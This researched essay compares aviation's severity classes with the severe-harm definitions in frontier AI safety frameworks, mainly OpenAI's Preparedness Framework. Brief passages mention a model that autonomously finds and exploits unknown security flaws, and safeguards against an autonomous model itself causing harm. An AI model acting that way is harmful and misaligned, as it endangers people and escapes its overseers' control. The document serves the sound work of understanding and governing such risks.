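# How bad is the worst category? Severity classes in aviation and severe-harm definitions in frontier AI frameworks

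## What a severity category is and what it decides

A severity category is a grade for how bad an outcome would be. Risk assessors rate likelihood separately, combine the two ratings, and compare the result with a criterion for which risks the organisation will accept. Aviation has long worked this way, with classes that run from negligible to catastrophic. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies that also depend on a definition of severe harm, and lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have written their own definitions. These definitions differ widely in how much harm they require. In aviation, an accident that kills a handful of people belongs in the worst class, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main safety policy of the company behind ChatGPT, concerns harm to thousands.

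### Hazard, outcome, severity, likelihood

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a hazard as any condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide for safety staff, uses a contaminated runway as its example. If a runway is covered in slush, the slush is the hazard. If an aircraft then lands, brakes poorly and runs off the far end, the overrun is an outcome of that hazard (ICAO also calls it a consequence). People often confuse hazards with outcomes, and the distinction can depend on one's point of view. A pilot may treat an engine shutdown in flight as a hazard, though it is also the outcome of whatever stopped the engine.

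Severity applies to the outcome, in this case an overrun, rather than to the slush. ICAO defines it as the extent of harm that might reasonably occur. An overrun onto level grass at walking pace does little harm, but one down an embankment at speed may break up the aircraft and kill people on board. Likelihood is the chance that a landing on this runway ends in such an overrun. To estimate it, ICAO suggests asking whether similar events have happened before and how much of the time the hazard is present. Two airports could give the same overrun the same severity but very different likelihoods if one has slush on three mornings a year and the other has it all winter.

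Assessors rate severity and likelihood separately, partly because different measures reduce each one. Ploughing snow off the runway makes an overrun less likely. A bed of crushable material past the runway's end makes an overrun less severe by stopping the aircraft gently, but it doesn't prevent the overrun. With a single score for "danger", assessors couldn't tell which of the two a safety measure had improved.

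The last step is deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. In the most common version of the method, assessors look up the severity and likelihood ratings in a grid. The organisation has already decided which cells it will accept, which it will tolerate after mitigation, and which require it to stop. No study of runways can determine where to draw those lines. ICAO calls acceptability "always a business, executive decision" and wants the highest level of management to make it. The severity category determines how unlikely an outcome must be before managers may accept the risk, with worse categories requiring lower likelihoods.

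### What the designers of a scale must choose

Whoever designs a severity scale has to decide how many classes it will have. ICAO's usual scale has five. The guide advises against three-by-three grids, because too many risks land in an uncertain middle, and suggests that more than five classes can be useful. Several of the AI definitions create only two classes, harm that meets the definition and harm that doesn't.

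A severity scale also sets where the worst class begins. That class has a lower limit but usually no upper one, so a crash that kills four people and a crash that kills four hundred get the same grade. A low starting point brings more outcomes under the strictest treatment, but it also puts events of very different size in the same class.

A severity scale must also specify which harms it counts. In aviation the obvious candidates are deaths, injuries and damage to aircraft, but a sample scale in ICAO's guide also grades losses of information, property, money, reputation and the organisation's ability to function. On that scale a single death falls in the second-worst class and multiple deaths in the worst. The worst class also includes the loss of more than half of an organisation's assets, a loss above 30 per cent of its annual budget, and sustained hostile coverage in the international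 press. An organisation that adopts this scale treats everything in the worst class as equally grave when it decides which risks to accept. Violations of rights are even harder to count because rights have no natural unit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in a comparison of AI laws that the European Union counts them anyway.

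The remaining choice is whether to rate what happened or what could have happened. If an aircraft stops ten metres past the end of the runway and everyone on board is unhurt, the event is minor by its actual outcome but could rank as catastrophic by what might have followed at a slightly higher speed. ICAO's phrase "might reasonably occur" means something between the harmless result and the worst imaginable one. ICAO concedes that assessors cannot draw that line objectively, so different users of the same grid may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. This room for judgment also invites abuse. ICAO's list of faults that inspectors often report includes assessors who consider only a harmless outcome and assessors who adjust the definitions until the risk falls in the green zone, where no action is required.

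### Frontier frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier framework is a company's published policy for managing the gravest risks of its most capable AI models, known as frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published one at the time.

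These documents change often. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.4. They also vary in how firmly they bind the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent on its criteria, three times the median. More recent frameworks are fuller, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some lacked quantitative thresholds.

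Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison act on capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do. A model that reaches a threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI derives its thresholds from a definition of severe harm. It writes threat models, which are plausible chains of events by which an AI system could lead to harm of that size, and works out what a model would have to be capable of for such a chain to hold. That capability becomes the threshold. For instance, one threshold for biology and chemistry is that a model can give people with only basic technical training enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's staff then test new models for the capability, and the company does not release a model that has it until safeguards are in place. The procedure doesn't require anyone to state the probability that a terrorist will use the model,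 or how many people would die.

OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding about capability was enough to require stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the wording of the thresholds may change.

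A fair reason for this approach is that nobody has records of terrorists using AI to cause pandemics, whereas airports have records of past landings. OpenAI says it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Microsoft, in a passage quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of frontier risks is still young. OpenAI does still consider likelihood. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the new laws, says the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The company then compares the model with predefined risk tiers, which are again mostly descriptions of capability.

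OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, are grades of capability, though a reader who comes from aviation could mistake them for neighbouring severity classes. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at Critical could open an unprecedented one. Both thresholds use the same definition of severe harm.

EU and US state laws now supplement the companies' own policies. The EU AI Act, enacted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do so, according to CSIS. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's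 SB 53* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

### Sorting outcomes and setting scope

A severity definition can serve two quite different purposes, and much of the disagreement between aviation and AI depends on which purpose is being considered.

Aviation uses its severity definitions to sort outcomes into classes. An overrun onto grass gets a class, as does one that destroys the aircraft, and an outcome with hardly any consequences is classed as "negligible". The AI companies mostly use a severity definition to decide which risks a policy covers. In a footnote to its definition of severe harm, OpenAI says that it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work and set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Severity is one of five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI tracks the matching capability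 under its framework.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a persuasion category, with a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, explaining that the framework addresses a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed that society at large must address many of the dangers of persuasion but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The dispute was about whether the framework would deal with manipulation at all, rather than which class manipulation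 belonged in, as it would have been on a scale that only sorts harms. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation among the risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and which uses a different definition, though the company calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

Moving the line has different effects in the two systems. If aviation raised the start of its worst class to a hundred deaths, a crash that killed forty would drop into the class below, and the airline would still have to rate the risk and decide whether to accept it, under a looser limit. When an AI company raises the line that sets the scope of its framework, the harms below it leave the framework, and how they are handled depends on any other policies the company has. The gap between "a few deaths" and "thousands of deaths" therefore doesn't show that AI companies tolerate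 a thousand times more harm than airlines do, and OpenAI nowhere says that a hundred deaths are minor. But OpenAI does need to explain how it handles the harms outside its framework. Risks inside it get written thresholds, review by an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee, and the footnote doesn't commit the company to any of these for other risks.

Some schemes do both jobs. In the EU, the concept of systemic risk determines what providers of the most capable models must assess in advance, while the Code of Practice classifies incidents afterwards by the harm they caused. CSIS gives the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The list includes a single death, as aviation's categories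 do, although one death is far below the thresholds in the US state laws.

The thresholds below therefore differ in kind as well as in size. Aviation's is where the highest of several severity classes begins, while the others are where a policy or law begins to treat harm as its gravest concern. OpenAI's definition serves as the example for the AI companies.

| Position | Where the worst class begins |
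|---|---|
| Aviation | Multiple deaths, or loss of the aircraft |
| AI companies (OpenAI) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| US state laws | More than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| European Union | No casualty or dollar figure; large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models |

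## Aviation's view: grade every outcome, and start the worst class at a few deaths

Aviation authorities assign a severity class to every outcome of a hazard, however slight, and their worst class starts at a few deaths. The boundaries between classes vary. ICAO publishes a general table for airlines, airports and air traffic services. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, uses one set of classes to approve aircraft designs and another for its own risk assessments. The European Union scores incidents on a scale that divides fatal accidents more finely than any of these.

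### ICAO's five classes

ICAO's table comes from the fourth edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859). The worst class, catastrophic, covers multiple deaths and the destruction of aircraft or equipment. The next class, hazardous, covers serious injury and major equipment damage. Major covers other injuries. Minor covers nuisance, operating limitations and the use of emergency procedures, and negligible covers outcomes with few consequences.

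Besides deaths, injuries and wreckage, ICAO's table grades lost safety margin, meaning how far an event moved a flight from normal operation towards an accident. If controllers must keep two aircraft five miles apart and the aircraft pass within two, most of the margin has gone, even though both land normally. An outcome is major if it reduces the margin significantly, and hazardous if the reduction is large. The table also grades crew workload. An outcome is major if extra work leaves the crew less able to cope with bad conditions. It is hazardous if they are so overloaded or distressed that nobody could rely on them to do their jobs accurately or completely, so a flight that lands safely can rank one class below a crash.

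ICAO tells assessors to count people who die or are seriously injured inside the aircraft, from contact with any part of it (including parts that have fallen off), or from jet blast. They should also consider aircraft damage that weakens the structure or makes the aircraft fly worse, and that normally calls for major repair. Damage to ground equipment counts if it makes aircraft harder to keep apart or to land.

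ICAO lists serious injury under hazardous and multiple deaths under catastrophic, but doesn't say where a single death belongs. Hazardous, the second-worst class, is the sensible choice because ICAO's alternative sample scale also puts a single death in its second-worst class. ICAO presents both scales as examples and expects each organisation to adapt them.

ICAO has been preparing a fifth edition of the manual to accompany a revision of Annex 19, the safety management part of the international aviation convention. The revision applies from 26 November 2026. In a letter to member states, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), ICAO said it planned to publish the new edition in the last quarter of 2025. Belshaw (2026), in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, told a conference of air traffic controllers that publication had been delayed to the first half of 2026 because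 the final review of the revision was late and resources were short. Staff were working to publish the manual before November.

There is no sign that the fifth edition has been published. ICAO's *Safety Management* web page still describes the fourth, but its news items date from 2025, so the page may be out of date. A new severity table looks unlikely, because ICAO summarises the revision as covering state safety programmes, safety management at drone operators and heliports, and better use of safety data, none of which requires new severity classes. The table could still change later, since Belshaw also reports that an ICAO working group is looking at a new definition of "safety risk".

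### Classes for design failures

Manufacturers have to classify failures before an aircraft carries passengers. For each system, engineers work out what a failure, or a combination of failures, would do to the aeroplane and the people in it. Regulators call the result a failure condition. The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) added three classes of failure condition to the US design standards for large aeroplanes, in section 25.4 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

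A major failure condition significantly reduces safety margins or the aeroplane's capabilities, significantly increases the flight crew's workload, or causes passengers or cabin crew physical distress and possibly injury. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins, leaves the flight crew too distressed or overloaded to be relied on, or seriously injures or kills "a relatively small number of persons" outside the flight crew. A catastrophic one would result in "multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". The section has no minor class because the FAA defined only the terms that its new rules use, and those rules limit the probability only of failures that are major or worse.

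Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, asked the FAA to take deaths out of the hazardous class, so that any death would make a failure catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would conflict with its own earlier safety findings, industry practice and the matching European guidance. Those are good reasons not to surprise manufacturers, but they don't address whether one passenger's death belongs in the worst class.

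Gulfstream and two industry associations wanted the hazardous class to cover only the aeroplane's occupants. The FAA kept the word "persons", so the class also covers people on the ground, such as someone killed by a falling part.

Engineers had long used a different test for the worst class, which was whether the failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing. This test is practical because it requires no estimate of deaths. An engineer can calculate whether an aeroplane with a jammed rudder remains controllable, but the number of people who survive a crash depends on where the aeroplane comes down and how fast rescuers arrive.

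The two tests can give different results. An aeroplane fails the older test if a failure forces the pilots to ditch in calm water, even if everyone survives. It passes that test if it flies on normally while toxic fumes kill several passengers. Boeing and the industry associations asked the FAA to connect the two tests in the new definition, but the FAA did so in its guidance instead of the regulation. Under that guidance, engineers should class a failure as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, unless more specific guidance provides otherwise. The older test also remains in the regulation for flight controls, where manufacturers must show that the aeroplane can continue to fly and land safely after any single failure.

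### The FAA's counts

Words such as "multiple" and "relatively small" leave assessors to decide where one class stops and the next begins. For risk assessments that involve more than one of its offices, the FAA uses numbers. The table below shows the classes in its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), also known as Order 8040.4C. An outcome belongs in a class if it meets any one of that class's entries. Hull loss means damage that destroys an aircraft or makes it uneconomical to repair.

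| Class | Harm to people | Harm to aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 or more deaths | Hull loss of a crewed aircraft with at least 1 death |
| Hazardous | 1–2 deaths without hull loss of a crewed aircraft; 3 or more serious injuries | Hull loss of a crewed aircraft without deaths |
| Major | 1–2 serious injuries; 3 or more minor injuries | Substantial damage to a crewed aircraft; hull loss of an uncrewed aircraft of at least 55 pounds |
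| Minor | 1–2 minor injuries | Minor damage to a crewed aircraft; substantial damage to an uncrewed aircraft of at least 55 pounds |
| Minimal | Negligible safety effect | Negligible safety effect |

The class doesn't depend only on the number of deaths. A light aircraft crash that kills the only occupant is classed as catastrophic, while an accident in which a taxiing airliner kills two ground workers and suffers no serious damage is classed as hazardous. The FAA doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a fatal crash that destroys the aircraft endangers the life of everyone on board, so the death toll may depend largely on how many people were on the flight.

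The FAA's table does not grade safety margin or crew workload, both of which ICAO grades. It also covers only unintentional effects, which leaves out sabotage, and it excludes commercial space flight.

### Two deaths and no aircraft lost

Suppose a faulty flight-control computer pitches an airliner sharply downwards during cruise. Two passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling and die. The pilots regain control and land at the nearest airport, and the airliner returns to service after an inspection.

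This is catastrophic on the ICAO table, because two deaths count as multiple deaths. It is hazardous under the FAA's order, which puts one or two deaths without a hull loss in that class, though a third death would have made it catastrophic.

The design rule is unclear here. Two deaths are "multiple", and the word "usually" means a failure can be catastrophic even if the aeroplane survives. But two passengers out of two hundred are a relatively small number of persons. The guidance on continued safe flight and landing doesn't make the failure catastrophic either, because the aeroplane landed safely. Hazardous is probably the better classification. The FAA wrote of fatal injuries to a small number of "persons", in the plural, so it must have expected some accidents with more than one death to be classed below catastrophic.

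The same texts also differ on how to classify a fire that destroys an aircraft on the runway after everyone has escaped. ICAO classes the destruction of an aircraft as catastrophic without requiring any deaths, while the FAA's order classes a hull loss without deaths as hazardous.

These disagreements are between neighbouring classes. The FAA and ICAO differ by a single death over where the worst class begins, and no aviation authority would treat two dead passengers as minor. Still, an airline using ICAO's table and an FAA office using the order could agree on every fact about the same faulty computer and hold it to different standards.

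### The case for grading everything

The FAA rewrote its severity classes in 2023 so that every outcome would fit into exactly one.

A scale that covers every outcome stops assessors from dismissing a harm as out of scope. If a passenger sprains a wrist in turbulence, the injury is minor, but the event still gets a severity class. The FAA requires its staff to document and report a hazard even when the risk is low enough to need no active management. Small events are much more common than crashes, so an authority that records them learns about weaknesses earlier and from more cases.

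Exclusive classes make disagreements easier to settle. If two offices agree that a hazard could cause four serious injuries, they can't disagree about whether that is major or hazardous, so any remaining dispute must be about likelihood. The table's classes aren't quite exclusive as written. An accident with one death and three minor injuries matches entries under both hazardous and major, and assessors have to take the worse of the two.

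Grading also lets assessors describe a hazard by its whole range of outcomes. The FAA wants them to rate the severity and likelihood of each possible effect separately. A slushy runway, for example, might lead to a slide onto grass, a collapsed wheel and a few injuries, or a fire that kills everyone on board. The hazard's risk level is the highest of any of these outcomes. The fire may carry the highest risk, but the collapsed wheel can if such injuries are common enough, and an assessment limited to mass deaths would miss them.

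The best argument for aviation's approach, though, is that it can account for accidents that haven't happened. The FAA acknowledges that people may rarely or never have seen a hazard's worst effects, so it lets assessors use near-misses, such as a runway incursion (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway that should be clear) or two aircraft passing too close together. If a near-miss put an aircraft in imminent danger, assessors may use it to predict outcomes at every level of severity.

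An airport might have forty runway incursions in a year and no collisions. Whether a truck leaves the runway two seconds before the landing aircraft arrives or two seconds after depends more on luck than on how well the airport is run. An authority that rated only actual outcomes would give this airport a perfect record, and it would record nothing worse than minor until there was a fatal collision. If it also rates the near-misses, it has forty pieces of evidence about how often trucks are in the way, and it can estimate how many such events would end in a dented wing and how many in a fire.

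Designers apply the same reasoning to hidden faults. The FAA calls an undetected failure significant if, together with one or more other specific failures or events, it would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. For example, if a backup pump has stopped working without anyone noticing, engineers must judge that fault by what would happen if the main pump stopped too, even though it has harmed nobody so far.

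An assessor who rates possible outcomes has to leave some out, because almost any event could lead to disaster with enough bad luck. The FAA lets assessors ignore effects with a probability below one in 100 billion, which excludes very little. ICAO limits the assessment to harm that "might reasonably occur", which excludes far more but leaves the assessor to decide what is reasonable.

### Three deaths and three hundred

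The detail ends at the top of the scale, where ICAO and the FAA put three deaths in the same class as three hundred. The severity class therefore can't help an authority choose between two equally likely hazards, one to a small commuter aircraft and one to a full airliner, when it can afford to fix only one. The scale seems to be precise in the wrong place, since it does separate one sprained wrist from three.

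The European Risk Classification Scheme makes the missing distinctions. It is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) and has applied since January 2021. National authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency use it to score occurrences, meaning incidents and accidents. The regulation requires the score to reflect the risk an occurrence posed, not its actual outcome. Assessors must identify the worst likely accident the occurrence could have become, then judge how close the occurrence came to it.

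To rate severity, assessors choose the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, which includes airborne collision, loss of control, runway excursion, fire and deliberate attack. They then estimate how many people could have died, based on the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated or high-risk area. The accident type and the estimate together determine a letter. The last column of the table shows each letter's numerical value when nothing remained to stop the occurrence from becoming an accident.

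| Score | Possible deaths | Value with no barrier left |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20–100 | 500,000 |
| M | 2–19 | 100,000 |
| I | 1 | 10,000 |
| E | None, injuries only | 1,000 |

Another letter, A, has a value of zero and is for occurrences that could not have led to an accident. The three letters from M to X cover the outcomes that ICAO's table puts in one catastrophic class. A hazard that could kill three people in a commuter aircraft scores M, and one that could kill three hundred scores X, which has ten times the value of M.

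The European Commission doesn't explain how it arrived at these values, but from I upwards they fit a rule of 10,000 points per death. One death gives 10,000, ten deaths give 100,000, fifty give 500,000 and a hundred give a million. If the Commission used that rule, a death counts the same in a large accident as in a small one, and the bands are there so that assessors don't have to guess an exact toll.

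The type of accident can also cap the score. Runway excursions have no band above 100 deaths, so a full airliner that slides off the runway can score S at most, while the same airliner on course to hit a mountain would score X.

### A near-collision, scored

The other half of the score measures how close the occurrence came to the accident. The European Commission lists eight barriers that can prevent an accident or soften it, in roughly the order in which they come into play, and gives each a weight:

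- sound design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (5)
- planning before the flight (2)
- regulations and procedures that people follow (3)
- people noticing the danger and acting on it (2)
- warning systems (3)
- late recovery from a potential accident (1)
- protections that limit the outcome once the event has occurred, including what the regulation calls "providence" (1)
- low energy, for slow events such as damage on the ground (1)

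Assessors identify the barrier that stopped the accident and add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Barriers earlier in the list don't count, since they failed to stop the accident. A table converts the total into a barrier score from 0 to 9, which amounts to halving the total and rounding up. Each point of the barrier score divides the occurrence's value by ten, so if W is the value of its letter in the table above and b is its barrier score, the occurrence has a value of W × 10⁻ᵇ.

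Suppose a controller's mistake sends two 180-seat airliners towards each other at the same altitude. The procedures meant to keep them apart have failed, and the collision warning on board doesn't sound. Nobody notices until the last moment, when one of the pilots sees the other aircraft and turns. They miss each other, and both flights land with everyone unhurt.

The worst likely accident is an airborne collision with more than 100 possible deaths, so the letter is X. Late recovery stopped the accident, which gives one point. The sound design of the two airliners earns no points, because they were about to collide despite it. The only later barrier that could apply is protections, for one more point. Some assessors would count it, reasoning that a glancing blow might have been survivable, and others wouldn't, but totals of one and two both convert to a barrier score of 1. The occurrence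 is therefore rated X1, with a value of 1,000,000 × 10⁻¹ = 100,000.

That is also the value of M0, an accident with 2 to 19 possible deaths that no barrier stopped. The scheme therefore gives a near-collision in which nobody was hurt the same weight as a fatal crash of a small commuter aircraft. A near-collision between two six-seat aircraft in the same circumstances would score M1, or 10,000.

The European Commission intends authorities to add up these values to compare types of accident. Ten near-collisions like the one between the airliners would count as much as one actual collision. A country with no fatal accidents for years could still find from its totals that airborne collision was its most serious problem. The colours that signal urgency also follow the values. Every score worth 5,000 or more is red, for high risk, and every one worth 10 or less is green.

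The scheme shows that graded classes in aviation can distinguish 3 deaths from 300. It only partly answers the objection, because its top band is also open-ended. A collision that could kill all 360 passengers in the example gets the same letter as the loss of an airliner with 101 passengers. If the rule of 10,000 points per death is right, the larger accident should be worth 3.6 million points. Adding a band above 300 deaths wouldn't solve the problem, because that band would be open-ended too.

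An open top band is less of a problem in aviation than it would be in some other fields, because the number of seats on an aircraft limits most accidents to a few hundred deaths. The European Commission also assigns the top band to an aircraft of any type in a high-risk area, where an impact could cause many deaths. It gives nuclear and chemical plants as examples, and an accident there could exceed the usual limit because the toll would depend on the plant rather than the aircraft.

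Unlike the other scales, this scheme helps authorities decide which problems deserve attention first. Engineers seeking approval for a new airliner still use the FAA's three classes or their European equivalents, which do not distinguish among catastrophic failures.

### Offices without lower classes, and assessors who disagree

In practice, aviation doesn't always grade every outcome. The FAA says some of its own organisations define no class below hazardous and catastrophic, the two that include deaths, and it doesn't expect them to. An office may also keep its existing method when a safety issue affects nobody else. Some offices use no grid and assess only the probability of a fatal outcome. The full scale mainly gives offices that have to work together a common language. An office that defines only the fatal classes is closer than aviation in general to an AI company with a definition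 of severe harm, because it leaves lesser harms ungraded.

The other difficulty, which ICAO concedes, is that people using the same scale give different answers. Some examples in its guide are basic errors. Inspectors have found organisations that assigned the same level of risk to a collision on a taxiway, where aircraft move slowly, as to a collision on a runway. ICAO also warns against ranking an unstable approach, where an aircraft comes in to land at the wrong speed or height, as less risky than untrained catering staff. Some organisations had copied their definitions from another company or bought a grid that a consultant sold to every client.

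Competent assessors can disagree too. To show how its method works, ICAO describes an airline that grounded its aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic and stored them for more than six months without following the manufacturer's instructions for long-term storage. The aircraft have missed mandatory safety work, and some parts are past their permitted life. ICAO rates the severity of flying such an aircraft as hazardous, and adds that the example isn't based on data. Since the definitions don't rule out either rating, another assessor could reasonably choose catastrophic, arguing that authorities make this kind of work mandatory to prevent crashes.

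ICAO's remedies are clearer definitions, training, written reasons for each rating, and assessment by a team instead of one person. The European scheme goes further on severity by using the number of seats on the aircraft, which is easier to agree on than what might reasonably have happened. But much of the judgment then moves to the barriers. Suppose the warning in the near-collision had sounded and the pilots had obeyed it. One assessor counts the warning system, worth three points, and the chance of a late recovery, worth one. The total of four gives a score of X2, which is red and worth 10,000. A second assessor agrees about everything that happened but thinks luck might have saved some of the passengers, so also counts protections. That brings the total to five and the score to X3, which is yellow and worth 1,000.

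## The companies' view: reserve the framework for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths

OpenAI's framework covers only harm above a minimum size, so a lot depends on how the company words that minimum.

### From "many individuals" to thousands

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risk, which it defined as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition expressly included existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this definition with one of severe harm, which kept the dollar figure but changed the human toll to thousands of people killed or gravely injured.

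A reader of the 2023 text could have argued that a hundred deaths counted as "many", but the 2025 text rules that out.

The new definition doesn't mention existential risk but still covers it, because thousands of deaths is only a minimum. Most accidents in aviation's worst class kill between a few people and several hundred, while OpenAI's category runs from thousands of deaths to the death of everyone alive. OpenAI expects that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. Under its definition, an outbreak that killed 5,000 people and one that killed 5 million would both be classed as severe harm.

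The 2025 definition still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, though it also published a second document, written to comply with new laws, that sets a much lower bar. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, but it described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training and didn't propose a new minimum for severe harm. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said a framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in preparation. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report for a model released in November, still uses the 2025 version's tracked categories and its High and Critical levels.

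### Five tests for a capability

OpenAI uses its definition to decide which abilities to track. Tracking an ability means testing new frontier models for it before release and preparing safeguards in advance. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the ability to a severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the ability that closely follow the potential for that harm
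- severe: at least one believable chain of events ends in harm of the defined size
- net new: people could not already cause the outcome at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right

The "net new" test depends on who is acting. A government laboratory could make a chemical weapon in 2021, but someone with basic technical training and an ordinary budget would have struggled. If AI enabled that person to make one, the risk would count as net new even though the weapon itself is old. The last test excludes slow harms that people can correct. If a harm built up over ten years and a company could stop it once it noticed, the risk would fail this test even if thousands might eventually die.

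Some extremely severe risks don't pass all five tests. A nuclear explosion in a city would be severe enough, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities out of its tracked categories. It explained that governments keep the essential knowledge secret, so a company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Even with a chatbot's help, a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI doesn't say which test these abilities failed, but it was most likely "measurable". Chemical weapons remain a tracked risk, although OpenAI regards them as less severe than biological weapons and uses its biological evaluations to cover both.

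OpenAI studies some abilities without fully tracking them, and calls these "research categories". They now include nuclear and radiological abilities and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, but they can still affect a release. If a model reaches High in a tracked category and can act autonomously over long periods, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

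### What High and Critical measure

OpenAI has three tracked categories and sets the same two levels in each. The table below paraphrases its thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help once connected to equipment |
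| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

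None of these thresholds includes a number of deaths or a sum of money. OpenAI describes the harm it associates with each one, but those descriptions don't form a severity scale either. At High in biology, the concern is that terrorists would use known agents more often, which is a matter of likelihood. At Critical, the concern is a new pathogen that could kill millions, so severity rises too. The self-improvement thresholds are the least like a severity scale, because faster research isn't itself a harm. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because rapid progress could create new risks faster than its staff could identify and control them.

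OpenAI also moved some thresholds in 2025 without changing the dollar figure in its definition of harm. In the beta, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires it to do so only in many well-defended critical systems, which is easier. For weapons, the beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. The 2025 version drops that condition, so the same model would now be High. The thresholds therefore reflect OpenAI's changing judgment about which abilities lead to severe harm, and OpenAI described the beta's levels as speculative.

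### From a threshold to a release

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI considers likelihood at this stage. It requires a report on the ways severe harm could still occur in the planned release, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. The framework doesn't set a maximum probability for the remaining risk.

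Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the rewrite was still under way in August 2026. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It also stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks, while other work continued under stricter controls. These steps may not meet a strict reading of "halt", but in August OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out.

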